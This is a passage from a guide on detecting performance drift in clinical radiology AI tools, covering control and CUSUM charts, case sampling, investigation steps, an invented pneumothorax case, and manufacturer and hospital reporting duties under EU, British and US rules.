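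Image monitoring could not have caught this change, and monitoring the AI's outputs might have missed it too. For example, suppose the old version finds two nodules in each of 40 scans, three in each of another 40, and none in the remaining 20. If the new version finds three in each scan of the first group, two in each scan of the second, and none in the rest, the versions disagree on 80 of the 100 scans. The distribution of nodule counts is still identical, so a KS test would not detect a difference. Detecting the change would require comparing both versions' results on the same scans.

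The update also complicates comparisons with scans taken before it. If the old version measured a nodule at 200 mm³ and the new one measures it at 250 mm³, the nodule will seem to have grown by a quarter even though it hasn't changed. Until the department knows how the versions differ, it should run the new version on the earlier scan before anyone compares the two scans.

A department can miss a real decline even when it monitors many signals. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated classifier that used 22 items of patient data rather than images. Its precision (PPV) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but no input monitor gave a reliable warning. The Jensen–Shannon alarms went off occasionally, but they had also done so before the drift began.

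### FAMOS and other tests of drift detectors

The FAMOS researchers tested a monitoring platform with two commercial AI products at two NHS trusts. Each trust processed its own radiographs and shared only summary results. The researchers monitored images and AI outputs for 898 chest radiographs, all from one trust because the platform had already deleted the other trust's data.

The researchers used a Microsoft model called RAD-DINO to turn each radiograph into a long list of numbers, which they condensed to 27. They then measured how far each radiograph was from the average and marked the most distant 78 (8.7%) as outliers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* attributes 90% of these to real image-quality problems, most often poor positioning, although its breakdown covers only 66 of the 78.

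That is useful for quality control but doesn't test for drift. The researchers set the limit close to the 90th percentile, so the method would mark nearly a tenth of the radiographs in any collection, however good they were. They also calculated the average from the same radiographs they were testing. If a new machine had altered half of them, the altered images would have shifted the average and might not have stood out. To detect drift, the platform would need to compare new images with images from a fixed earlier period.

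For the AI outputs, the researchers did use a baseline. They estimated how often each product should report each finding in patients of a given age and sex, and kept a running total of departures from those rates. An alarm meant that the odds of a finding seemed to have doubled or halved. One product set off three alarms, for hazy shadowing in the upper lungs and two features of the aorta, and the other set off one, for a mass in the middle of the chest.

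Some or all of these may be false alarms. The researchers gave each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, with separate charts for rises and falls, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four alarms. Neither manufacturer updated its product during the study, and nobody checked the AI's answers against a reference standard.

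FAMOS can't show how quickly the platform would detect drift, because the researchers did not introduce a change at a known time. The dashboard took a mean of 20 seconds to display a new image, but it takes many images to establish that the distribution has changed. Several of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The study does show that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring on its own computers without sending patients' images elsewhere.

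Experiments outside radiology give a better idea of false alarms and delay. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) used data on people's incomes to simulate 30 days of monitoring with five detectors, including the KS test. The population stability index, a common measure, gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 records. A Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms but often caused real drift to be missed.

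In tests on satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that detectors generally caught more shifts as the number of images in each batch rose, although the gain varied between methods. Larger batches also take longer to fill. The paper left out this time because it depends on the setting, but in a hospital it would often be the main delay. A batch of 500 takes less than three days to fill for a tool that processes 200 chest radiographs a day, and almost a year for one that processes ten scans a week.

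Waiting for confirmed diagnoses can take longer still. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tested a detector that measured precision directly, with 300 cases a day. When the correct answers arrived a week late, the alarm was also a week late. When they arrived a month late, the detector raised no alarm during the simulation, which lasted about 33 days. Image and log signals are less certain, but this delay makes them worth having.

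### Choosing cases for radiologists to check

Investigators can usually use the signal that raised an alarm to choose a more relevant sample of examinations and a narrower question. A random sample of all examinations is a poor way to follow up, because most of the cases will be unrelated to the alarm.

| Signal | Cases to sample | Question for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate rises on one machine | Flagged examinations from that machine, before and after the rise | Is the finding present? If not, what did the AI mark? |
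| Flag rate falls | Unflagged examinations with scores just below the threshold, and any whose report mentions the finding | Is the finding present? |
| New AI version | Scans on which the two versions differ most | Which result is right, and would the difference change the patient's care? |
| New scanner or setting | Flagged and unflagged examinations from that scanner | Is the finding present, and is the image good enough to judge? |
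| Patients become younger or older | Examinations from the group that has grown | Is the AI's result right, and is the tool meant for this patient? |
| Unusual image appearance | The outliers and some ordinary images | What is unusual about the image, and is the AI's result still right? |
| Run count falls or failures rise | None until IT staff have traced the fault | Did a missing result delay anyone's care? |

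When the suspected change is large, the number of cases needed can be small. In the example of the upgraded X-ray machine, the share of radiographs scoring above 0.6 doubled from 10% to 20%. If 0.6 is the flagging threshold, the earlier PPV was 67% and all the extra flags are false, PPV will have fallen to about 33%. By the sample-size formula for two audits, about 31 flags from each period are enough to detect this drop, and a radiologist could review them all in an hour or two.

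The department should mix the cases from both periods and hide the dates, the machine and the AI's score. A radiologist who knows the AI is suspected of getting worse will tend to find more faults in its results on the later cases. For the same reason, it is better to ask radiologists whether a pneumothorax is present than whether the AI has got worse. Including cases from the same weeks on a machine that wasn't upgraded will help show whether the upgrade is responsible for any drift.

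A sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate the tool's overall sensitivity, since cases just below the threshold are the most likely to be misses, but it can show whether the change affected the AI's answers. The reviewer should also read the voluntary feedback for the same machine and dates. Three earlier comments about skin folds in Room 2 are weak evidence by themselves, but the reviewer would learn from them what to look for.

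If the AI performs just as well on the new images, the department can add them to its reference data so that the same harmless change doesn't keep triggering alarms. Mayo Clinic does this when an algorithm proves adequate with new scanner settings.

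## Deciding whether a signal is drift, and what to do

Disagreement rates, flag rates and error flags change every month, mostly by chance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes this with two terms from factory quality control. Common-cause variation is the predictable scatter of a system working as usual. Special-cause variation is an unexpected change in the system. A control chart helps a department tell them apart.

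### Control charts

Suppose a department compares an AI tool with the radiology reports on 400 examinations a month, and the baseline disagreement rate is 3%. To make a control chart, it follows these steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the monthly rate: √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) = 0.85 percentage points.
2. Set limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline: 0.4% and 5.6%, or between 2 and 22 disagreements a month.
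3. Plot the rate every month.
4. Investigate any month outside the limits.

The limits have to come from a fixed period when the tool was known to work. If the department recalculates them every month from recent data, a slow rise in disagreements will raise the limits too.

With limits this wide, chance alone pushes the rate above the upper limit in only about one month in 380, but a real rise can also stay within the limits. If the true rate rises to 5% and stays there, the department will see about 20 disagreements a month, with only a 28% chance each month of exceeding 22. The average wait for an alarm is 3.6 months, and about one department in seven would still have no alarm after six months. A rise to 4% would take about 18 months to detect.

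### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses from month to month. The department chooses a reference value, usually halfway between the monthly number of disagreements it expects (here 12) and the number it wants to detect (here 20), which gives 16. Each month it adds the number of disagreements to the running total and subtracts 16, resetting the total to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a set limit, here 8.

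new total = max(0, old total + disagreements − 16)

In the invented data below, the true rate rises to 5% at the start of month 4.

| Month | Disagreements | Rate | Outside control limits? | Disagreements − 16 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.8% | No | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 3.5% | No | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5% | No | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5% | No | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 5.3% | No | +5 | 7 |
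| 6 | 17 | 4.3% | No | +1 | 8 (alarm) |
| 7 | 22 | 5.5% | No | +6 | 14 |

The control chart signals no alarm in any of these months. The CUSUM chart signals an alarm in month 6, although that month's count was only one above the reference value.

With a limit of 8, false alarms are about as rare as on the control chart, roughly one every 400 months. The average wait for an alarm after a rise to 5% falls modestly, from 3.6 months to 2.7, but long waits become much less common. About one department in 40 would have no alarm after six months, instead of one in seven. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends CUSUM for small, gradual shifts in radiology data, which methods that compare successive time windows tend to miss.

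The chart has to be set for the size of change that matters. With a reference value of 16, a rise to 4% adds nothing on average, because the department would then see 16 disagreements a month. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2022), which presents a version of the chart for monitoring joint-replacement surgery, warns that badly chosen settings can cause false alarms and long delays. *KAISEN* (2026) measured the effect of the alarm limit in 48 simulated runs with clinical risk models, which don't use images. With a low limit, the chart detected 41 of the 48 shifts and gave 59 false alarms. Doubling the limit cut the false alarms to 11, but the chart detected only 38 shifts and took about twice as long on average to detect them. All 59 false alarms at the low limit came from 11 of the runs, so an unlucky department could get several in a row.

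A department can also update the total after every examination, which is useful when monthly volumes vary. Each disagreement then adds ln(0.05 / 0.03) = 0.511 and each agreement adds ln(0.95 / 0.97) = −0.021. The FAMOS researchers charted running totals of this kind for AI outputs.

### Many charts and repeated tests

A hospital that charts five patient groups separately for each of ten tools has 50 charts. If each chart covers 400 examinations a month, the hospital should expect one or two false alarms a year above the upper limits. Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations to catch drift sooner would raise the expected number to about 21 a year.

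Small groups make this worse. With 40 examinations a month and a 3% baseline, the usual formula puts the upper limit at 4.4 disagreements. Five or more would occur by chance in about 0.7% of months, more than twice the rate for the larger groups. The chart is also nearly useless for detecting a rise to 5%, because it would take 21 months on average to do so. A department should combine small groups or collect their data over a longer period.

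*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This is less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. It suits a hospital that can accept investigating some false alarms as long as most alarms are real.

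Testing the same data repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a reviewer checks cases after an alarm and tests the accumulated results at the 5% level after each of ten batches, there is about a 19% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing has changed. A sequential test avoids this. It uses the same scores as the CUSUM chart, 0.511 for a disagreement and −0.021 for an agreement, but doesn't reset the total at zero. The reviewer concludes that the rate has risen to 5% if the total reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77, and that it is still 3% if the total falls to ln(0.20 / 0.95) = −1.56. These limits allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real rise. On average, the test takes about 330 examinations if the rate has risen and 275 if it hasn't, compared with about 540 for a test with a fixed sample size.

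Before testing for a loss of accuracy, the department should also decide how large a loss it can tolerate. Dolin and colleagues test whether performance has fallen by more than a preset margin, rather than whether it has fallen at all. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and sensitivity falls from 180 of 200 cases (90%) to 160 of 200 (80%). The 95% interval for the fall is 3 to 17 points, so the tool has almost certainly got worse, but the department can't be confident whether the loss is more or less than 5 points. The department could keep the tool in use until someone proves that the loss is unacceptable, or only while someone can show that it is acceptable. In this example, the tool would stay in use under the first rule and be withdrawn under the second. The second rule is safer for a tool whose misses could kill a patient, and the department should choose between the rules before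 it sees the data.

### An order of investigation

After an alarm, the quickest checks should come first, because a mistake in the data would make the later, more expensive ones worthless.

| Order | What to check | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing or wrong inputs | Fewer runs than eligible examinations, or images of the wrong type or patient group |
| 2 | Version changes | The signal began when the AI, scanner, PACS, report template or extractor changed |
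| 3 | Feedback coverage | One keen reporter joined or left, or a meeting prompted more flags |
| 4 | Case mix | The overall rate changed, but the rate within each patient group did not |
| 5 | Radiologist behaviour | The change affects some readers only, or readers now judge old cases differently |
| 6 | The model | The AI makes more confirmed errors on comparable cases |

A fault in feedback coverage can produce a signal without any drift, but a version change usually doesn't rule drift out. If disagreements rose on the day of a scanner upgrade, the upgrade may have made the AI less accurate, so the department still has to check the AI's errors on the new images. A signal can also have more than one cause. If a patient may already have been harmed, the department should stop relying on the AI's result before investigating.

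Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, which groups possible causes on branches leading to the fall in performance. They also suggest that the monitoring team subscribe to hospital mailing lists to hear about policy changes in advance. *RAISE* (2023), a proposed safety framework for radiology AI, calls for a retrospective analysis of the model's errors when drift is suspected. If performance really has fallen, the framework calls for a full clinical review and a repeat of the original quality-control study.

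### When the patients have changed

In the surgical ward example, PPV fell from 67% to 27% only because pneumothorax became rarer. A department that sees only the fall in PPV can use the flag rate to find out whether the patients or the tool changed.

| | Before | Fewer pneumothoraces | Lower specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 73% |
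| PPV | 67% | 27% | 27% |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% |

The flag rate halves if the patients changed and more than doubles if the tool lost specificity. The department can also estimate the new prevalence from the radiology reports and put it into the PPV formula with the baseline sensitivity and specificity. If the formula gives a PPV of 27% and the audit also finds 27%, rarer disease is enough to explain the fall, but if the audit finds 15%, something else has changed too.

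The mix of patients can also change the disagreement rate. Suppose radiologists disagree with the AI on 2% of outpatient examinations and 6% of inpatient examinations. If a quarter of the examinations are of inpatients, the overall rate is 3%. If that share rises to three-quarters, the overall rate rises to 5%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged. This is the same rise as in the CUSUM example. The department can correct for it by weighting each group's rate by that group's share of examinations in the baseline period, which brings the overall rate back to 3%.

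Seasonal changes need similar treatment. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the value expected from known sources of variation, then charting the difference between the observed and expected values. For a chest tool, for example, the department could compare each January with earlier Januaries. But adjusting for known variation can hide a real problem. If the AI is worse on inpatients, a rise in their number means more patients get wrong results, even if the tool hasn't changed.

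### Is it the tool or the reader?

According to Carey, Hugh Harvey told the 2026 congress that trends matter more than single cases. His rule is that consistent disagreement from all radiologists points to the AI, while disagreement from only one points to that radiologist. A department can apply this rule to its own figures. Suppose eight radiologists each read 50 of the month's 400 examinations, and there are 20 disagreements with the AI. If each radiologist has two or three, the cause probably affects everyone. If one has nine and the other seven have 11 between them, the rate for the seven is still about 3%, and the investigation should start with the first radiologist's worklist, which may include images from a different scanner or sicker patients. If the worklist doesn't explain the difference, a colleague should read the nine cases, mixed with some on which the radiologist and the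 AI agreed, without knowing what either concluded.

Radiologists' performance also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Workshop results may not hold in a clinic, and the experts in the paper's own experiments are simulated. But if a department moved its AI-supported reading to a later session and specificity fell by a similar amount, radiologists would disagree more often with an AI that was correctly calling scans normal.

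FAMOS plotted a CUSUM chart for each reader, using the site's average agreement with the AI (70% at the second trust) as the reference. No reader's total crossed a limit. This kind of chart can't show whether a reader has changed or has always differed from the average. Someone who always agrees 60% of the time will be 18 agreements below the expected total after 180 cases. The department should compare readers with their own earlier rates to detect a change, and with their colleagues on similar cases to find an outlier. FAMOS also reports that readers at the second trust fitted the task around clinical and on-call duties, while those at the first had dedicated sessions. Workload could therefore explain some of the difference between the trusts.

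Rereading old cases is a cleaner test of whether the readers have changed. The department takes 100 examinations from the baseline period, removes the dates and asks the same radiologists to read them again under the original conditions. The stored AI results are the same as before, so if disagreement on these cases has risen, the readers have changed. If it hasn't, the cause is more likely to be the new images, the new patients or the AI. The test can't detect a change in the readers that occurs only in a busy clinic.

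### Choosing a response

According to a 2026 review in BMJ Future Health, the response to drift should take into account its speed and severity. The strength of the evidence also matters, because a department can justify reviewing more cases on much weaker evidence than it needs to retire a tool.

| Response | What justifies it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More sampling | One alarm without confirmed errors | Patients remain exposed while staff collect cases |
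| User warning | A plausible risk of harm, even if the cause is unknown | People may forget it or start to distrust correct results |
| Threshold recalibration | Scores have shifted, but still separate sick patients from healthy ones | Doesn't help if the AI has lost that ability |
| Return to an earlier version | Errors began with an update, and the old version works on current images | The old version may be unavailable or have faults of its own |
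| Suspension | Likely serious harm, or no way to rule it out quickly | Patients lose the tool's benefits |
| Retirement | No workable fix, too little benefit, or a better replacement | Staff have to change their workflow |

A department can suspend the tool for only one scanner or patient group, and keep it running there in shadow mode to collect evidence. *Logging and incident management*, from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), lists possible corrective actions that include supplier updates, phasing out a system, buying a new one, and changing workflow, training or communication. Changes to workflow, training or communication may be the right response if the tool works but people use it badly.

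Someone also needs the authority to act. Sergey Morozov argued at the 2026 congress that an AI governance committee should have the power to decommission a tool, start a training programme or take a problem to the vendor. A committee that meets every three months is too slow for a dangerous fault, so one named person should be able to suspend a tool the same day.

### Harm from waiting and harm from withdrawal

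Suspending a tool can harm patients, even though it seems cautious. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax, and radiologists find 94 of them without AI. With the AI, they accept all its correct flags but catch only half the cases it misses, because they have come to trust it.

| | Found by AI | Added by radiologists | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 94 | 6 |
| AI with 90% sensitivity | 90 | 5 of 10 | 5 |
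| AI with 80% sensitivity | 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 |
| AI with 80% sensitivity, users warned | 80 | 16 of 20 | 4 |

The working tool prevents one miss, and the drifted tool causes four. With r for the share that radiologists find alone and c for the share of AI misses that they catch, the tool helps only if its sensitivity is above:

(r − c) / (1 − c) = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 88%

So a tool with a sensitivity of 85% could sound useful and still do more harm than good. Whether it does depends heavily on c. If a warning raised c from 50% to 80%, as in the last row, even the drifted tool would be better than none. But 80% is optimistic, and a department shouldn't assume that one email will achieve it.

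The department can use the same numbers to work out how certain it needs to be before it suspends the tool. Suspension prevents four misses per 100 pneumothoraces if the fault is real and causes one if it isn't, so it leads to fewer expected misses whenever the chance of a real fault is above 20%. This calculation leaves out false alarms and delays. The department would need stronger evidence to suspend a tool that finds many cases radiologists miss.

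For other tools, withdrawal mainly slows the work. At Mayo Clinic, median turnaround rose by 25 minutes when specialists had no AI outline of the brain and neck arteries. Cook and colleagues report that the algorithm runs about 159 times a week, so withdrawing it would add about 66 hours of work a week if the extra turnaround is all staff time. Before a department relies on suspension as its safety plan, it should check whether it has enough staff to work without the tool.

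### AEGIS: writing the rules in advance

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden that sets rules for such decisions. It is designed mainly for manufacturers that retrain a model on new data. At each round, the software separately assesses whether the new candidate model is good enough to deploy and whether the model already in use is still safe. The first assessment results in one of four decisions, and the second in an alarm or no alarm.

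The version for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses these rules, in order:

1. Reject the candidate if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if it is close to a safety limit, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below a fixed reference.
3. Give conditional approval, with closer monitoring, if 30% to 70% of the monitored data items have changed in distribution.
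4. Otherwise, approve it.

An alarm about the existing model goes off if its performance on new data falls below a safety floor or too far below its earlier level, or if more than 90% of the data items have changed.

AEGIS compares each version with the previous one and also with a fixed reference, the first approved version, to guard against a slow decline. If a manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, sensitivity could fall by ten points over ten updates without failing a check.

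Over 11 rounds of sepsis data, the software produced all four decisions because the researchers altered the data to trigger them. They state that this tests the decision logic, not the detection of unplanned drift. In one round, they corrupted the data so badly that sensitivity fell to 0.428. The software rejected the candidate model and raised an alarm about the existing one, leaving no safe model to use. A hospital needs a plan for that situation, which usually means working without the AI.

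The rules also have weaknesses. Under those in an earlier version of the paper by Afdideh and colleagues, a batch in which 80% of the data items had changed would be above the range for conditional approval but below the limit for an alarm. A candidate that passed the other checks would therefore get full approval, while one with a 50% change would get closer monitoring. In another round, the software approved a candidate with a sensitivity of 0.697, although in the previous round it had sent one with 0.702 for clinical review. The researchers acknowledge that a simpler set of rules would have sent both for review.

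A more realistic test compared patients from two hospitals. The drift score gave no false alarms, but at its preset limit it detected none of the differences in batches of 100 patients, 11% in batches of 200 and all of them in batches of 500. A small hospital could wait months for a batch that large.

The researchers also applied AEGIS to software that outlines brain tumours on MRI. AEGIS rejected a candidate model because its average overlap with the expert outline was 0.723, below the released model's 0.742. But scores varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. If the test set contained about 200 patients, as the study's totals suggest, each average has a standard error of about 0.022, which is larger than the difference between the two models. Comparing the models patient by patient would be more precise, but the rule used only the averages.

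AEGIS is a retrospective simulation, its thresholds are illustrative, and it doesn't directly detect a change in the relationship between the data and the diagnosis. Hospitals that buy locked tools don't retrain them, so they can't use most of AEGIS as it stands. Like AEGIS, though, they can use a fixed reference and decide separately whether to accept an update and whether to keep using the current version.

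### A case with conflicting evidence

In this invented case, a hospital uses a pneumothorax tool with a threshold of 0.60 on two X-ray machines. The emergency department's machine takes 1,000 chest radiographs a month and the clinic's takes 700. About 1% show a pneumothorax. In early July, the AI lead receives three pieces of evidence:

- Radiologists' error flags fell from about 12 a month to 5 in June.
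- An audit of January to June found that the AI detected 88 of 100 pneumothoraces, compared with 90 of 100 at baseline.
- The log shows that the flag rate on the emergency machine has fallen from 6% to 2.5% since late May.

The AI lead works through the checks rather than dismissing the log, even though the radiologists seem happier and the audit is reassuring.

The AI processed every eligible radiograph, and its version hasn't changed. But on 25 May, an engineer upgraded the emergency machine's image-processing software. The same radiologists are still sending flags, but they report fewer false alarms from that machine, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in flags. Radiology reports mention pneumothorax as often as before, so rarer disease doesn't explain the lower flag rate. Radiologist behaviour can't explain it either, because the AI computes its result before anyone reads the image.

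The AI lead then splits the audit by machine and date.

| | Pneumothoraces | Detected by AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency machine after the upgrade | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| All other radiographs | 88 | 82 | 93% |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 88% |

The audit looked reassuring because most of its cases came from before the upgrade. With only 12 cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide, from 25% to 75%. But if sensitivity were still 90%, the chance of six or more misses in 12 would be about one in 2,000. The AI lead also chose this group based on the log and the upgrade date, not by searching the audit for the worst result.

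The three sources no longer conflict. The upgrade lowered the AI's scores, so the AI raised fewer false alarms and missed more pneumothoraces. Radiologists noticed the false alarms but not the misses, so they sent fewer flags.

The same day, the AI lead switches off the display of results from the emergency machine and leaves the tool running there in shadow mode. A warning would not be enough, because a sensitivity of 50% is far below the break-even point of 88%. Suspending the tool on the clinic machine would be hard to justify, because that machine's software and flag rate haven't changed, but the hospital postpones its upgrade. Radiologists had reported five of the six pneumothoraces that the AI missed. The sixth appeared on a CT scan the next day, so a radiologist corrects the original report and informs the treating doctor. A colleague re-reads the other unflagged radiographs taken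 on the emergency machine since its upgrade, starting with those with the highest AI scores.

All six missed cases scored between 0.46 and 0.58, just below the threshold, which suggests recalibration might work. The manufacturer proposes a threshold of 0.45 for the new image-processing software. Over the next three months in shadow mode, the AI detects 27 of 30 pneumothoraces on the emergency machine, and its false-alarm rate returns to the earlier level. The interval for sensitivity still runs from 74% to 97%, so the committee can't be sure that sensitivity is above 88%. It switches the display back on, tells radiologists that the AI's negative results from this machine are still under review, and has an expert check every disagreement until the audit has 100 cases.

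## Reporting to manufacturers, regulators and registries

In the pneumothorax case, the hospital corrected one patient's report, hid the AI's results for one X-ray machine and asked the manufacturer for a new threshold. Other hospitals may run the same AI on images from the same upgraded software, and they won't learn of the problem unless somebody tells them. Most of the legal duty to do so falls on the manufacturer, which depends heavily on hospitals to report what went wrong.

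### One missed pneumothorax under three sets of rules

The patient whose pneumothorax both the AI and the radiologist missed might become breathless overnight, need a chest drain after the CT scan and spend three extra days in hospital. The duty to report this harm depends on the country.

| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer must report | Serious incidents, and significant increases in other incidents | Serious incidents, and significant increases in incidents | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred |
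| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 days for a serious public health threat | The same | 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| What the hospital must report | Varies by country; AI Act duties start in 2028 | No duty in the surveillance regulations | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days |

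In the European Union, the hospital reports the case to the manufacturer, which judges whether it is a serious incident. The Medical Device Regulation defines this as an incident that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in a person's health or a serious public health threat. This case probably qualifies, so the manufacturer would have to report it to the national authority under Article 87. The Regulation also requires member states to encourage clinicians to report, and some, including Germany, make it mandatory.

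Cuocolo and colleagues explain how this fits with the manufacturer's other duties. Article 83 requires the manufacturer to have a surveillance system that collects data on the device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, and to use the results to update its risk assessment, clinical evaluation and labelling. Article 88 requires it to look for patterns in incidents that aren't individually serious and to report a significant increase.

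The EU's AI Act adds duties for hospitals, which it calls deployers. Under Article 26, a hospital must use a high-risk tool as instructed, assign people to oversee it, watch for unexpected behaviour, report incidents and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data systematically. Neither set of duties applies to medical devices yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. Even then, a hospital that audits once a year should keep its logs for longer than the six-month minimum, because otherwise half the year's logs will be gone before the audit.

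Great Britain's rules are in *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024), which became law on 16 December 2024 and, under their commencement clause, took effect six months later. *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025), an announcement from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), confirms the start date of 16 June 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance wrongly gives 1 October 2024. The College may have confused these regulations with the rules on software inventories, which did start on that date. The new duties cover only devices that reached the market or went into service on or after 16 June 2025, so a department with an older installation should ask the manufacturer in writing which rules it follows for that tool.

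British hospital staff can report the case through Yellow Card, the MHRA's scheme for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices. The Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report adverse incidents through Yellow Card, Datix (a hospital incident system) or a similar tool, whether or not the vendor is involved. Its definition of an adverse incident includes even events that affected only a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If the MHRA notifies the manufacturer of a report, the manufacturer must decide whether the incident is serious. If it decides the incident isn't serious, it must explain why, and the MHRA can overrule the decision.

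An upgrade to the X-ray machine changed how the AI performed, so both manufacturers may have to report this case. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* calls for a report from each company when an incident arises from the combined use of their devices. If a hospital informs only the AI vendor, the X-ray manufacturer may not know to warn other owners of the machine.

In the United States, the FDA's medical device reporting rule (Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires the hospital itself to tell the manufacturer if staff conclude that the missed pneumothorax amounted to a serious injury and that the AI may have contributed. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The manufacturer must in turn tell the FDA, and the report goes into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience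 (MAUDE) database, which anyone can search. Hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

### Why gradual loss of accuracy rarely becomes an incident

Radiologists caught the other five pneumothoraces that the AI missed on the emergency machine, and nobody came to harm. Such cases can still be reportable under British guidance, because the MHRA's test is whether a repeat might lead to death or serious deterioration. The MHRA's *Examples of incidents to report under the vigilance system* (2025) lists a glucose monitor that gives no alarm, although the user feels unwell and treats the problem in time. It also lists an AI tool that helps to identify normal X-rays and misses an abnormality, leading to a wrong, delayed or missed diagnosis.

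Taken literally, this guidance could cover a large share of all AI misses of dangerous conditions. A pneumothorax tool with a sensitivity of 90% misses ten in every hundred pneumothoraces even when it performs as the manufacturer specified. The MHRA doesn't exempt known risks. It gives the example of a heart attack after a stent operation, which is reportable even though the instructions list it as a possible complication. American law makes it easier to treat a miss as normal, because it defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A single miss doesn't show that a tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% has failed to meet its specification.

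If the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% over two years, then at a hospital with 100 pneumothoraces a year it will miss 15 instead of 10. No one can tell which five are extra, and each miss looks like the errors staff have always seen. The decline has no date and no identifiable patient, so it is hard to describe on a form designed for single events.

Trend reporting is meant for this kind of problem, but it usually starts from the incidents that a manufacturer has heard about. If 100 such hospitals use the tool, total misses rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year. If the hospitals report about 1% of these to the manufacturer, it receives 15 reports instead of 10. It would get 15 or more in about one year in twelve even if the tool's performance had not declined, so it has little reason to suspect drift. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method for its surveillance plan, and it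 must report an increase only if it considers that the increase could significantly worsen the balance of risk and benefit.

The British regulations separately require manufacturers of in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood, to report a significant increase in erroneous results compared with the performance stated in the instructions. This duty would suit drift much better, but it does not cover an imaging AI that starts to miss more disease than its manufacturer claimed.

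A measured decline in performance can still qualify as an incident. The British definition of an incident includes deterioration in a device's performance, and the MHRA's reporting criteria cover identified issues as well as actual events. The hospital in the pneumothorax case can show that sensitivity was 50% on the emergency machine after the upgrade and 93% elsewhere. This comparison is better grounds for a report than any one of the six misses. The manufacturer might reply that its software hadn't changed and that the hospital had altered the images. However, the definition also covers inadequate instructions, which could include a manual that doesn't warn users to recheck the threshold after an upgrade.

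Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024) compared the American and European systems in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*. They write that both have the same weakness, because surveillance focuses on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths rather than on whether a device keeps performing well. The EU requires clinical follow-up after sale but lets its extent vary with the device's purpose and risks. For the most part, nobody has systematically assessed radiology AI after approval.

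### What reaches MAUDE

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% described actual harm and 66% a hazard that could have caused it. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events, so a reviewer who looked only for faulty algorithms would have missed most of them. Only 7% of the events came from the way people used a device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as those caused by device problems.

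In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of roughly 950 AI devices accounted for nearly all the MAUDE reports. These included a blood-glucose meter and a laboratory system that identifies microbes, neither of which reads medical images. They also criticise the database for missing information and for categories that don't suit AI. A category such as "malfunction" doesn't distinguish a crash from a missed cancer or show whether the patient population had changed.

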